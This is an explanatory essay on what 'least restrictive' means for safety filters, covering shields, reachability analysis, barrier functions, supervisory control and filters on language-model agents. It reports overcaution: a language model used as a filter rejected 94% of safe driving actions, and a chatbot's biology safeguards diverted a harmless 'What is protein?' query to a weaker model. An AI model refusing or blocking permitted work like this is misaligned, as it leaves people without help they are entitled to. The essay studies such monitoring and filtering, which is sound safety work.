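# Defining the least restrictive intervention when it is uncertain which actions are safe

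## What does it mean to intervene as little as possible?

A safety filter checks each action before it takes effect and allows, changes or replaces it. Engineers put such filters between a robot's controller and its motors, between a learning program and the machine it is learning to run, and between the users of an AI model and the model's answers. Designers usually promise that the filter will prevent a specific catastrophe and otherwise restrict actions as little as possible. They tend to define the catastrophe precisely, but "as little as possible" is harder to define and has several meanings even when it is certain which actions are dangerous.

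### The parts of a safety filter

The proposed actions may come from a controller that an engineer tuned by hand, a policy that a program learned from rewards, or a person (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, *Data-Driven Safety Filters*). The filter does not need information about the proposer's goal. It uses the *state*, the quantities that describe the system now and are enough to predict what it will do next (for a drone, roughly its position and velocity), and the *failure set*, the states that must never occur. The same approach works for software. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies safety filters to language-model agents and gives the example of a shopping assistant whose failure set contains every bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living.

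The *backup* is the action, policy or weaker model that takes over when the filter rejects a proposal. A ground robot's backup is often to brake to a halt and stand still. A chatbot's backup can be another chatbot. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous biology requests to the language model Fable 5. When a classifier flags a request, the request goes to a less capable model. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, according to an Anthropic support page.

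Refusing to act is often a natural backup in a chat window, but it fails when the situation keeps changing whether or not the model acts. Pandya and colleagues note that if a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, refusing to steer can cause the accident.

### Harmless now, unsafe all the same

A drone flying towards a wall too fast to stop or turn is still outside the failure set (the states that count as failures), but it is going to crash. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) use this case in their review *The Safety Filter* to distinguish states that are not failures from states that are safe. A state is safe only if some way of acting from there avoids the failure set for ever. An action is unsafe if it takes the system out of the safe states, even if nothing breaks at the next step.

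One of the experiments by Pandya and colleagues has the same structure but involves no physics. A shopping cart starts over a budget of $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. Removing a cheap item lowers the total, so on its own it looks like an improvement, but it also uses up one of the five removals. After enough cheap removals, no remaining choice brings the cart under budget. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed one run this way.

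A filter that judges each action by its immediate result will intervene late in such cases. Pandya and colleagues trained a version of LlamaGuard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, for a simulated driving task, using labels that recorded only whether the next state was a failure. They paired it with a recovery policy that reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. The pair did not do substantially better than the agent without a filter, because by the time the classifier flagged a danger, there was usually too little room left to recover.

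The filter has to look ahead, which requires a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields, which are filters computed from a finite model of the system, to reinforcement learning. It gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The shield must slow the car long before the edge, at a point where no sensor could detect anything abnormal. The model can be coarse, but it is necessary because nobody can tell when the fall becomes unavoidable without assuming something about how the car brakes.

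### Three meanings of "as little as possible"

One meaning is that the filter allows the largest possible set of actions. Alshiekh and colleagues ask for "minimum interference", meaning that a shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. One filter is more permissive than another if it allows every action the other allows in each state and, in at least one state, more. This comparison doesn't depend on who proposes an action or why. In one of their designs, the shield gives the learning agent the list of allowed actions before the agent chooses, so it never has to correct a choice. The usual term "least restrictive" refers to this meaning. A least restrictive filter blocks an action only if nothing done afterwards could keep the system safe, which is an exact criterion when the model is known.

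Intervening as little as possible can also mean making the *fewest interventions*, so that the filter overrides the proposer at as few steps as possible. The number of overrides depends on the proposer as much as on the filter, since a timid driver may never trigger a filter that a reckless one triggers every second. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds the proposer fixed and compares filters by their "filter-inactive sets", the states in which each filter leaves that proposer's action unchanged.

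The remaining meaning is to make the *smallest change* to each action, which can be measured when actions are numbers such as speeds or steering angles. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) split a filter into a set of controls it may output and a rule for choosing among them. Their "least restrictive" filter leaves the proposed controls unchanged until the system reaches the boundary of the safe states, then switches to the backup. Their "smooth least restrictive" filter also intervenes only at the boundary, but it picks the safe control closest to the proposed one. In a simulated blimp flight, switching to the backup avoided the obstacles but made the controls jump to their limits, and choosing the closest safe control smoothed out these jumps.

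Where responses are not numbers, someone has to rank them by hand. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, includes a template with eight responses, including warning, restricting the scope of an operation, requesting approval and blocking, and selects the least burdensome one that prevents the harm. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), which presents a safety monitor for robots that work beside people, contains a machine-checked proof that the monitor always chooses the least severe response its policy permits. The proof is relative to the policy and the severity ranking, both of which people wrote.

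Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) say in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* that a filter should minimise both how much and how often it intervenes, but these two goals conflicted in their drone tests. A controller tried to fly a small quadrotor back and forth, 1.5 m to each side, while the filter had to keep it within 0.75 m. The standard filter minimised only the next correction, while the new versions also took into account the corrections they predicted over the next few steps.

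| Steps over which the filter minimised corrections | Mean number of corrections (of 497 steps) | Mean overall size of corrections (m) | Mean largest correction (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 2.96 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 81 | 2.89 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 175.4 | 2.51 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 194.2 | 2.03 | 0.30 |

The one-step filter changed the controls on about 15% of the steps and the ten-step filter on about 39%, but the ten-step filter made gentler corrections. The one-step filter restricted the controller less by number of corrections, while the ten-step filter restricted it less by their overall size, which is the square root of the summed squares of all corrections in a run. The ten-step version also flew better, cutting the back-and-forth jitter near the boundary from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm.

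Size itself is ambiguous, because the smallest change at each step need not add up to the smallest change over a whole run. Wabersich and colleagues define their ideal filter by the total,

$$\int_0^\infty \lVert u(t)-u_{\text{des}}(t)\rVert\,dt,$$

where $u_{\text{des}}(t)$ is the action the proposer wants at time $t$ and $u(t)$ is the action the filter passes on. They add at once that hardly anyone can build it, partly because the filter sees only what the proposer wants now and not what it will want later.

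If the proposer is a fixed controller, a designer can estimate how much correction will be needed later. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) did so in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* by training a network to predict how much correction each state would still require. In simulated flights around two obstacles from 100 starting conditions, the total of squared corrections averaged 101.3 with their filter and 200.5 with a filter that minimised each correction separately. Both filters kept every flight safe. In the flight the paper describes in most detail, the first command met the safety condition, and the conventional filter passed it unchanged. The new filter altered it, and the total for that flight fell from 218.0 to 93.6. That first correction was unnecessary if the aim is to allow as many actions as possible, but right if the aim is to keep the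 total change as small as possible.

One practical reason to start from the set of allowed actions is that computing it requires only a model of the system. The other two quantities depend on what the proposer will do next, and we cannot simulate a human driver or a chatbot user ten steps ahead with any confidence.

### False blocks and misses

A filter can make two kinds of error. A *false block* is a safe action that the filter refuses, and a *miss* is an unsafe action that it allows. If "unsafe" is the positive label, these are false positives and false negatives, respectively. (Some papers use the opposite labels. Pandya and colleagues, for example, count refused safe actions as false negatives.) *Conservatism* is the extent to which a filter refuses safe actions to avoid misses.

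You can learn very little about a filter from either error rate alone. A filter that refuses every action has no misses, because it never allows an unsafe one, but it is useless. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot that never hits the furniture because it never moves, which customers may still return. Their milder example is the early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway. Allowing every action eliminates false blocks, but such a filter is also useless because it never stops anything unsafe.

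Refusing every action is safe only if the backup is safe. In the driving task, Pandya and colleagues used several general-purpose language models as the filter. GPT-5, on its minimal thinking setting, rejected 94% of the actions after which a good driver could still have kept the car safe. When the model chose the steering itself, 59.4% of runs ended in failure.

People sometimes knowingly accept false blocks. Anthropic expected many for biology users of Fable 5 and accepted them, reasoning that misuse could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026, asking "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

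Other false blocks come from how the filter checks actions. Many filters check only whether the backup would work after the proposed action, so they can block an action even when some other plan would keep it safe. Kim and colleagues compare two such methods. Model Predictive Shielding simulates one more step of the proposer's plan followed by the backup, and blocks the step if that fails. Gatekeeper tries many times for switching to the backup and looks for the latest one that works. For example, suppose a car is just before a level crossing, with braking as its backup. Driving one more step and then braking would leave it on the rails, so Model Predictive Shielding stops it before the crossing. If the car could safely drive on for three seconds and brake on the far side, gatekeeper can discover this and let it cross. Kim and colleagues prove that whenever Model Predictive Shielding allows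 the proposer's action, gatekeeper does too.

A specification can also limit both errors explicitly. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) require that a safe continuation always exists after the filter's output. They also require that whenever the filter overrides the proposer, a plan drawn at random from the filter's sampling distribution would have been safe with probability at most ε. At ε = 0, the filter intervenes only when no safe continuation exists. More and better samples bring a filter closer to that ideal, as long as the model that scores them is right.

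### A car that has to stop

More computing does not help when a fact about the world is unknown. For example, a car is 10 m from a stationary obstacle. A driver or a program proposes a speed, the filter caps the car's speed v at this point, and the car then brakes at a constant rate b (in m/s²) until it stops. The state is the distance and the speed. The failure set contains every state in which the car reaches the obstacle while still moving, and the backup is full braking. The example ignores reaction time.

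Braking from speed v takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers v²/(2b) metres before it stops. It stops in time exactly when

$$v^2 \le 2 \cdot b \cdot 10.$$

A cap below the highest speed that satisfies this produces false blocks, and a cap above it produces misses. When there is only one decision and one number to cap, the three meanings of minimal intervention lead to the same cap, because the highest safe cap allows the most speeds, overrides the fewest proposals and reduces the overridden speeds the least. Any remaining disagreement about the right cap must come from b.

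The braking deceleration b depends on the road: it is 1 m/s² on ice, 4 m/s² on a wet road and 8 m/s² on a dry one. A speed cap set for a dry road allows speeds that lead to a collision on ice, while a cap set for ice blocks speeds that are safe on a dry road. When b is unknown, it is therefore unclear which speeds the filter should allow.

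## What is the least restrictive controller when the model is known?

Suppose everyone knows that the road is wet, so the braking deceleration b is 4 m/s². The stopping condition 10 m from the obstacle is then v² ≤ 2 · 4 · 10 = 80, so the highest safe speed there is √80 ≈ 8.94 m/s, or about 32 km/h.

The car has a single right answer because all its safe speeds lie below one number. Most systems are more complicated. A robot may have a dozen possible moves in each of a thousand states, and two filters that both keep it safe may each allow moves that the other blocks. If the model is exact and the filter can observe the state, a third filter can always allow everything that either of them allows and still be safe, and one safe filter allows every move that any safe filter allows.

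### Safe behaviours can be combined

Ramadge and Wonham developed supervisory control theory in the 1980s for systems that move from event to event, such as production lines. A *supervisor* watches the events and can prevent some of them, called controllable, but not the others, called uncontrollable. Eclipse's *Module 3.2*, part of a course on computing supervisors automatically, gives the example of a machine with a button and a motor. The supervisor can prevent the motor from starting, for instance because somebody is standing too close, but it cannot stop the operator from pushing the button.

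In this theory, a behaviour is a set of event sequences that contains every beginning of each of its sequences. A behaviour is *controllable* if a supervisor can hold the system to it without preventing any uncontrollable event. This means that whenever the system has followed a sequence in the set and an uncontrollable event can come next, the sequence extended by that event is also in the set.

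Now combine two controllable behaviours into one set. Suppose the system has followed a sequence from the combined set, and an uncontrollable event occurs. The sequence came from one of the two behaviours. That behaviour is controllable, so it also contains the longer sequence, and therefore the combined set does too. The combination is controllable, and if neither behaviour contained a forbidden sequence, the combination contains none either. The same argument works for any number of behaviours, so we can combine all the controllable behaviours that satisfy the safety specification. The result is itself controllable and safe, and it contains every other one. Its technical name is the *supremal* controllable behaviour. (The supervisor must be able to see every event. If it cannot, there may be no largest behaviour.)

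Wonham and Ramadge (1987), in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, find the largest behaviour without listing them all. They start from everything the specification allows and repeatedly apply the same shrinking operation. The supremal behaviour is the largest *fixed point* of this operation, meaning the largest set it leaves unchanged. If a finite-state machine can describe the system and the specification, the procedure reaches this set in finitely many steps. Heymann, Lin and Meyer, in *Synthesis of Minimally Restrictive Legal Controllers for a Class of Hybrid Systems*, describe the method as using the specification as a first draft of the controller, then tightening it wherever the controller could not have prevented a violation. If nothing is left at the end, no safe controller exists.

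The largest behaviour usually leaves many decisions open. In another of Eclipse's examples, two machines can process the same products, and the supervisor allows either or both. Someone who wants the machines to wear evenly can add a rule that alternates between them. Heymann and colleagues see this as the main practical benefit, because if an engineer adds a second controller that is already safe, the minimally restrictive one never interferes with it, and nobody has to verify the pair again.

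### The iteration on five states

The same reasoning applies to states. A set of states is *safe* if it contains no failure states and each of its states has an action that is certain to keep the system inside the set. The union of two safe sets is also safe, because each state in the union has an action that is certain to keep the system inside one of the two sets. The union of all safe sets is the *maximal safe set*.

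For example, a small robot that works near a slippery ramp can be in five states, and "fallen" is the only failure. Where the table gives two next states, the floor determines which one occurs.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | wait | dock |
| Dock | leave | corridor |
| Corridor | wait | corridor |
| Corridor | return | dock |
| Corridor | advance | ramp |
| Ramp | brake | ramp or ledge |
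| Ramp | reverse | corridor or ledge |
| Ledge | brake | fallen |
| Ledge | reverse | ramp or fallen |

The procedure starts with the set of four states that are not failures. In each round, it keeps a state only if at least one action there is certain to lead to a state that was in the set when the round began.

1. The ledge drops out, because both of its actions can end in a fall. The ramp survives this round, since the ledge was still in the set when the round began.
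2. The ramp drops out, because both of its actions can end on the ledge.
3. The dock and the corridor both survive, since the robot can wait in either. Nothing has changed, so the procedure stops.

The maximal safe set is the dock and the corridor. The least restrictive filter allows every action that is certain to keep the system in this set, so it blocks only "advance" in the corridor.

No method could find a larger safe set, because the final result contains every safe set. Any safe set lies within the four starting states, and each of its states has an action that is certain to stay inside the set. The first round therefore removes none of these states, and neither does any later round, for the same reason.

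The example also shows that combining safe sets can make a filter less restrictive. The dock alone is a safe set because the robot can wait there forever, and the corridor alone is also a safe set. A filter built on the dock forbids leaving it, and a filter built on the corridor forbids returning to the dock. A filter built on their union allows both moves.

The procedure depends only on which next states are possible, not on their probabilities. It would remove the ramp whether braking there failed once in a million attempts or half the time. A simplified model, such as the one used for the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, has to include everything the real system can do. It may also include things the real system can't do, and these can only shrink the safe set. The filter is then least restrictive for the model, but it may block actions that are safe in reality.

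### A game against disturbances

Nobody can list every speed and distance in a table. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, extended the method to continuous motion by treating safety as a game. The state x changes at the rate

$$\dot{x} = f(x,u,d),$$

where u is the control and d is a disturbance that the controller cannot influence. The calculation assumes that the controller commits itself first and that the disturbance then does the worst it can. This order errs on the side of caution. In one of their examples, a group of cars follows another on an automated highway. The cars behind can measure the gap and the relative speed, but they don't know the acceleration of the vehicle ahead, so it counts as the disturbance. "Known model" here means that the designer knows how hard the vehicle ahead can brake, though not when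 it will.

To solve the game, choose a margin g(x) that is negative exactly in the failure set, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have, starting from x, if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. For a system that moves in time steps, so that f gives the next state, Hsu and colleagues write the equation as

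$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

The smallest margin is the lower of the margin now and the smallest margin after the best available action. A computer solves this equation much as it handled the five states, by starting with V = g and recomputing the right-hand side until the values stop changing. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set. In continuous time, the equation becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and the method is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

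For the car, the best action is full braking. If s is the distance to the obstacle, the car comes to rest with

$$V(s,v)=s-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

metres to spare. On the wet road, 10 m away, this is 10 − v²/8, which reaches zero at 8.94 m/s. At 5 m the limit is only 6.32 m/s.

The least restrictive controller of Tomlin and colleagues allows any control while V is positive. At V = 0, it allows only controls that keep V from falling, whatever the disturbance does. If the car accelerates at rate a (negative when it brakes), V changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), so full braking is the only control allowed at V = 0. The filter therefore does not intervene until the last possible moment.

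The controller can also restrict when an action happens. In another example, two aircraft on conflicting courses must stay 5 nautical miles apart. Their only evasive manoeuvre is for both to turn right, fly a half circle and resume their courses. If they start too early, they may come too close during or after the manoeuvre. The controller therefore forbids the manoeuvre at first, then permits it, and finally forces it at the boundary of the maximal safe set. The procedure found these limits in three rounds. A wider turn made the safe set larger.

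### Where the exact answer stops being exact

Finding V takes a lot of computation because the standard method stores it on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) used a grid of about 5.1 million points for a simulated wheeled robot with only three variables, two for position and one for heading. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but the approximation has errors, so the guarantee no longer holds automatically.

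A filter with a good V can still fail if it acts too slowly. The theory assumes that the filter can intervene the instant the system reaches the boundary, but real controllers update at intervals. Borquez gave the robot an exact model and perfect knowledge of its position, and paired the filter with a controller that ignored obstacles. With updates every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, only 5 to 11 runs out of 100 stayed safe, because the robot could cross the boundary between updates. Borquez then enlarged the unsafe region by the distance the system could cover in one interval, and 67 to 86 stayed safe. The remaining failures occurred because the backup manoeuvre also assumed continuous control.

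The same correction applies to the car. If it may hold its speed for 0.1 seconds before the brakes engage, it needs 0.1v + v²/8 metres to stop, and the speed limit at 10 m falls from 8.94 to about 8.55 m/s. The filter is still no more cautious than necessary, because the lower limit is exact for the more accurate model.

### Small corrections and large sets

A filter that intervenes only at the boundary of the safe set can be unpleasant to use. Hsu and colleagues warn that if a controller keeps trying to leave the set, the filter overrides it repeatedly and the system chatters along the boundary. The usual remedy is to project each proposed action onto an allowed set, which means replacing it with the nearest action in that set. How much this restricts the controller depends on which set the designer chooses.

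Borquez and colleagues work out the full set of controls that preserve safety in each state. At the boundary, their switching filter uses only the control that moves away from danger fastest. A blimp that can both turn and climb may have other safe controls there, and the filter discards them even though the literature calls it least restrictive. Projecting onto the full set keeps them all.

Many projecting filters use a *control barrier function* instead. This is a function h(x) that is non-negative on some safe set and whose value the controller can always keep from falling too fast. At each moment the filter solves

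$$\min_u \lVert u-u_{\text{des}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge -\alpha h(x),$$

where u_des is the proposed action and α is a positive number that the designer picks. The constraint limits how quickly the system may use up its remaining margin. When the control enters the equations of motion linearly, a computer can solve this problem quickly enough to do so at every step.

A barrier function can restrict the proposer in two ways. First, the safe set that h defines is generally smaller than the maximal one, because engineers often have to use whatever valid h they can find. When V is smooth, they can use V itself as h and recover the maximal safe set. Second, even with V as h, the limit on the rate rules out some safe actions.

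The car shows the second effect. It is 10 m from the obstacle on the wet road and travelling at 8 m/s, so V = 10 − 64/8 = 2 m. The driver wants to hold this speed. That is safe for another quarter of a second, after which the car must brake fully. With h = V, the barrier constraint becomes

$$a\le b\left(\frac{\alpha V}{v}-1\right).$$

For α = 1 per second, the right-hand side is 4 · (2/8 − 1) = −3, so the filter makes the car brake immediately at 3 m/s². For α = 4, the driver may hold the speed but not increase it, and for α = 10, the driver may accelerate at up to 6 m/s². Although each filter makes the smallest change that its own constraint permits, the first blocks an action that the maximal safe set allows, so making the smallest correction does not guarantee the largest allowed set.

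Borquez and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulated blimp, where their parameter γ plays the role of α. At γ = 0.75, the filter kept pushing the blimp away from obstacles, and the blimp took a winding, inefficient route. At γ = 4, the blimp flew much closer to the boundary. They recommend a high value, partly because the filter still acts slightly before the boundary. The filters that acted early kept the blimp clear of the obstacles, while the two that waited for the boundary let it clip them slightly because the grid and time step were finite.

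People may also prefer the more restrictive filter. In *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025), 83 people drove in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. One filter took over completely at the last moment, and another used a barrier constraint to make smaller corrections earlier. The second gave drivers more agency, comfort and satisfaction, and it was at least as robust. A driver's sense of control evidently depends on more than the number of actions the filter allows.

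### Learning behind a perfect filter

The largest allowed set matters most when the proposer is still learning. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter which keeps overriding a reinforcement-learning agent need not leave it with a worse policy. Many researchers have worried that it would, because such an agent improves by trial and error.

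Their result concerns a *perfect safety filter*. For a state s in the maximal safe set, let A_safe(s) contain the actions that are certain to keep the system in that set. A filter φ, which turns a proposed action a into an executed one, is perfect if

$$\phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ for every } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The least restrictive controller always outputs a safe action and never changes one that was already safe. By this definition, it can replace an unsafe action with any safe one, not necessarily the nearest.

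The agent trains with the filter in place, as though the filter were part of its environment, and afterwards acts through the same filter. The theorem then has three parts:

- The system never leaves the maximal safe set, either during training or afterwards, whatever the agent proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter, provided that its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold.
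- If the learned policy comes within ε of the best return possible behind the filter, then the filtered policy comes within ε of the best return that any safe policy could earn.

The third part holds because, in every state, the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Every output is safe, and the agent can get any safe action by proposing it. The best result over all proposals is therefore the best result over all safe actions. So the equations that define the best long-run return are the same for the filtered problem and for the original problem restricted to safe policies. Since these equations have only one solution, the two best returns are equal.

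Both conditions in the definition are necessary for this argument. A filter that kept the robot in its dock would meet the first condition, since waiting is always safe, but it would fail the second because it would block the safe move into the corridor. If the reward were in the corridor, the robot could never earn it, however long it trained.

The theorem compares the agent only with the best policy that never fails, so staying safe can still reduce the reward it earns. For example, the agent could not collect a reward on the ledge. The theorem also covers only long-run performance, not how quickly the agent learns.

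Oh and colleagues assume that the maximal safe set is not empty, that a perfect filter for it exists and stays the same over time, and that every training run starts inside the set. They also assume that the system's dynamics and rewards don't change and that the rewards are bounded. In practice, building such a filter requires knowing the maximal safe set exactly.

They could not meet that condition in their experiments, which used Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. A small wheeled robot had to reach a goal among four pillars in one task and drive quickly around a circle in the other, and it had to avoid touching the surrounding wall in both. It had 72 sensor readings in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for a grid, so the researchers trained a neural network to approximate V and the backup. One filter used the network's value directly. The other simulated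 the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup, and allowed the action only if the robot came safely to a stop.

The researchers ran each method five times, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The filter that simulated the backup had no safety violations. The filter that relied on the network had some, but fewer than either unfiltered method: a standard learning algorithm whose runs ended at the first violation, and an algorithm that limits expected violations. Final returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned faster than the others and ended with a higher return.

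These are good results for imperfect filters, but a weak test of the theorem. Like other filters that check only one backup, the simulating filter can block safe actions, and the experiments do not measure how many it blocked. On the goal task, the shortest route often avoided the pillars, so the filter had little chance to do harm. The count of zero violations covers only the agent's training, not the backup's earlier training in the simulator, which lasted 2 million steps, at least 13 times as long.

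Under uncertainty, the designer can no longer assume that the maximal safe set is known. The agent can still start in a clearly safe place, and the designer can still bound the rewards, without knowing exactly how the system behaves. But nobody can calculate v²/(2b) without knowing b. The same problem arises for the robot near the ramp if nobody knows whether its brakes always hold there. If they do, the ramp belongs to the maximal safe set, because the robot can brake and stay where it is, and the filter should allow "advance". If the robot can slide, the filter should block "advance". The iteration gives an exact answer for each case, but it does not determine which case is real.

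## Why is there sometimes no single least restrictive answer?

The argument for merging safe filters assumes that the filter sees every event and has to rule out failure completely. If either assumption is false, merging two safe filters can produce an unsafe one, even if the designer knows the whole model. There may then be several safe filters, none more permissive than the others, and loosening any of them would make it unsafe.

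### An event the filter cannot see

Suppose an AI agent could read a confidential folder (*a*) and send one email to an outside address (*b*). The email can leak something only if the agent has already read the folder, so *b* is unsafe only after *a*. The filter can open or close the folder and can block the email, but it cannot tell whether the agent has read the folder because the folder keeps no log.

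Two different filters are safe:

- The *email filter* keeps the folder closed until the email has gone out, then opens it.
- The *folder filter* opens the folder from the start and always blocks the email.

Neither the email filter nor the folder filter can be loosened safely. If the email filter opened the folder any earlier, or the folder filter ever allowed the email, the agent could read the folder and then send the email. Neither filter is more permissive than the other, because only the folder filter allows reading at the start and only the email filter allows the email at all. If there were a log of who reads the folder, there would again be a single least restrictive answer, which is to leave the folder open and allow the email until the agent has read something.

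Supervisory control theory has a name for the condition that the merged filter violates. Komenda, Lin and van Schuppen (2019), in *A Uniform Approach to Maximal Permissiveness in Modular Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, give it in a compact form. Let L be everything the system can do, K the behaviour that the filter allows, and O(w) what the filter sees of a sequence of events w. K is *observable* if, for all sequences w and w′ in K with O(w) = O(w′) and every event e,

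$$we\in K \ \text{ and } \ w'e\in L \quad\Rightarrow\quad w'e\in K.$$

If two histories look the same to the filter and it allows an event after one, it must also allow that event after the other, provided the event can happen there. A filter can produce a behaviour if and only if the behaviour is both controllable and observable.

The email filter's behaviour and the folder filter's behaviour both pass this test. The merged behaviour contains both the empty history, in which nothing has happened, and the history *a*. The merged filter allows *b* after the empty history, and the two histories look the same, so it must also allow *b* after *a*, which is the leak. The union of two observable behaviours is therefore not always observable, although the union of two controllable behaviours is always controllable.

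In *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013), Cai, Zhang and Wonham call the ordinary test "myopic" because it compares only histories that the behaviour itself contains. The email filter never lets the agent read the folder before the email goes out, so the test never compares the empty history with *a*. That comparison becomes necessary only after the merger.

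If the filter can detect every event it can prevent, there is a unique largest behaviour and therefore a single least restrictive answer. Suppose the office filter could not close the folder. It would then have to block the email, because the agent might already have read the folder, and that would be the only answer. The designer has a choice only because the filter can close the folder but cannot detect whether the agent has read it.

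Not every unbeatable filter is good. Yin and Lafortune (2016), in *On Maximal Permissiveness in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems*, call a safe filter *maximal* if no safe filter allows everything it allows and more. Earlier methods usually found a maximal filter greedily, by allowing as many events as possible at each decision. Yin and Lafortune point out that allowing fewer events now may make it possible to allow more later, and that the greedy result may leave out behaviour people need. The folder filter is maximal, but it never lets the agent send the email. The email filter lets the agent do both things if it does them in the right order.

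### Picking one of the maximal filters

One response is to require a stronger condition than observability, so that merging works again. The older such condition is *normality*. When there are also events the filter cannot control, normality prohibits it from preventing any event it cannot see. There is then always a unique largest behaviour, but it is often small.

Cai and colleagues proposed a condition between the two, *relative observability*. The designer fixes a reference behaviour C, such as everything the best filter would allow if it could see all events. The test compares each history in K with every lookalike in C, including those that K excludes. Merging works because every behaviour is tested against the same C. If the merged behaviour allows an event after some history, one of its components does too. That component passes the test, so it also allows the event after every lookalike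 in C where the event can happen, and so does the merged behaviour.

In the office, C contains the history *a*, because a filter with a log would let the agent read the folder. The email filter now fails, since it allows *b* after the empty history but not after *a*. The largest relatively observable behaviour is that of the folder filter. The answer is unique, but it excludes a safe alternative that many offices would prefer. (Normality gives the same answer here.)

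In larger systems, relative observability can allow much more than normality. In an example from Cai and colleagues, two vehicles travel along a one-way track with four sections and must never be in the same section. The supervisor cannot see a vehicle leave section 1. When one vehicle is in section 3, a supervisor based on relative observability can let the other into section 1 and hold it there. Under normality, the supervisor is not allowed to prevent a move it cannot see, so the other vehicle must wait at the station until the track is clear.

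Another test used a factory cell with five automated vehicles, where a supervisor that sees everything has 4,406 states. The number of states is only a rough measure of how much a supervisor allows, but zero means no supervisor of that kind exists. In the table, the first digit of an event number identifies the vehicle.

| Hidden events | States with relative observability | States with normality |
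|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4,406 | 3,516 |
| 21 | 4,348 | 0 |
| 41, 51 | 3,854 | 0 |
| 31, 43 | 4,215 | 1,485 |
| 11, 31, 41 | 163 | 0 |
| 13, 23, 31, 33, 41, 43, 51, 53 | 579 | 0 |

The number of states the supervisor keeps depends heavily on which events are hidden. In the last row, eight events are hidden but event 11, in which the first vehicle enters its first zone, is visible, and the supervisor keeps 579 states. When event 11 and only two others are hidden, it keeps 163. Someone with money for one more sensor could use such a table to decide where to put it.

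Another response is to specify which behaviour the filter must allow. In *range control*, the designer specifies both the largest acceptable behaviour K and a smallest acceptable behaviour R. *On the Maximally-Permissive Range Control Problem in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems* (Yin and Lafortune, also 2016) gives the first algorithm that finds a maximal safe filter containing R. If the office requires that the agent be able to send its email, only the email filter qualifies, and if it requires that the agent be able to read the folder at once, only the folder filter does. If it requires both, no filter qualifies, and the office learns that it needs a log.

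Range control doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because several maximal filters may contain R. It also leaves part of the decision to whoever specifies R. I think this is better than using a greedy algorithm, which also makes that decision but leaves nobody responsible for it.

### A risk that two steps share

There may also be no single least restrictive answer when the filter has complete information but some risk is acceptable. Suppose a delivery robot passes two places on each trip. At each place it can take a short cut with a 3% chance of a fall, or a detour with no risk. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a fall per trip.

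A filter may allow the short cut at the first place and block it at the second, or the other way round. Either way, the risk is at most 3%. A filter that allows both short cuts lets the robot take both, and the risk is then

$$1-0.97^2=0.0591,$$

or 5.91%, which is too much. There are again two maximal filters, and merging them breaks the limit. When failure has to be impossible, this problem doesn't arise, because any number of steps with zero risk still add up to zero risk. A limit on the total makes the steps compete with each other.

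A designer can avoid the competition by judging each step separately. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute for each action the lowest probability of failure that is still achievable after it. Their shield allows an action if

$$\delta\cdot\text{risk of the action}\le\text{risk of the safest action in that state},$$

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. They chose a relative threshold because in some states every action is risky, and a fixed limit could leave the agent with nothing to do.

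This rule has a single answer for each δ, but δ doesn't limit the risk of the whole trip. Suppose each detour also carries a 1% risk and δ is 1/3, so the shield allows actions with up to three times the lowest risk. It then allows both short cuts, and a robot that takes both exceeds the 5% limit. If the detours carry no risk, any δ above zero blocks both short cuts, although the operator would have accepted one of them.

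### Ranking filters by what they block

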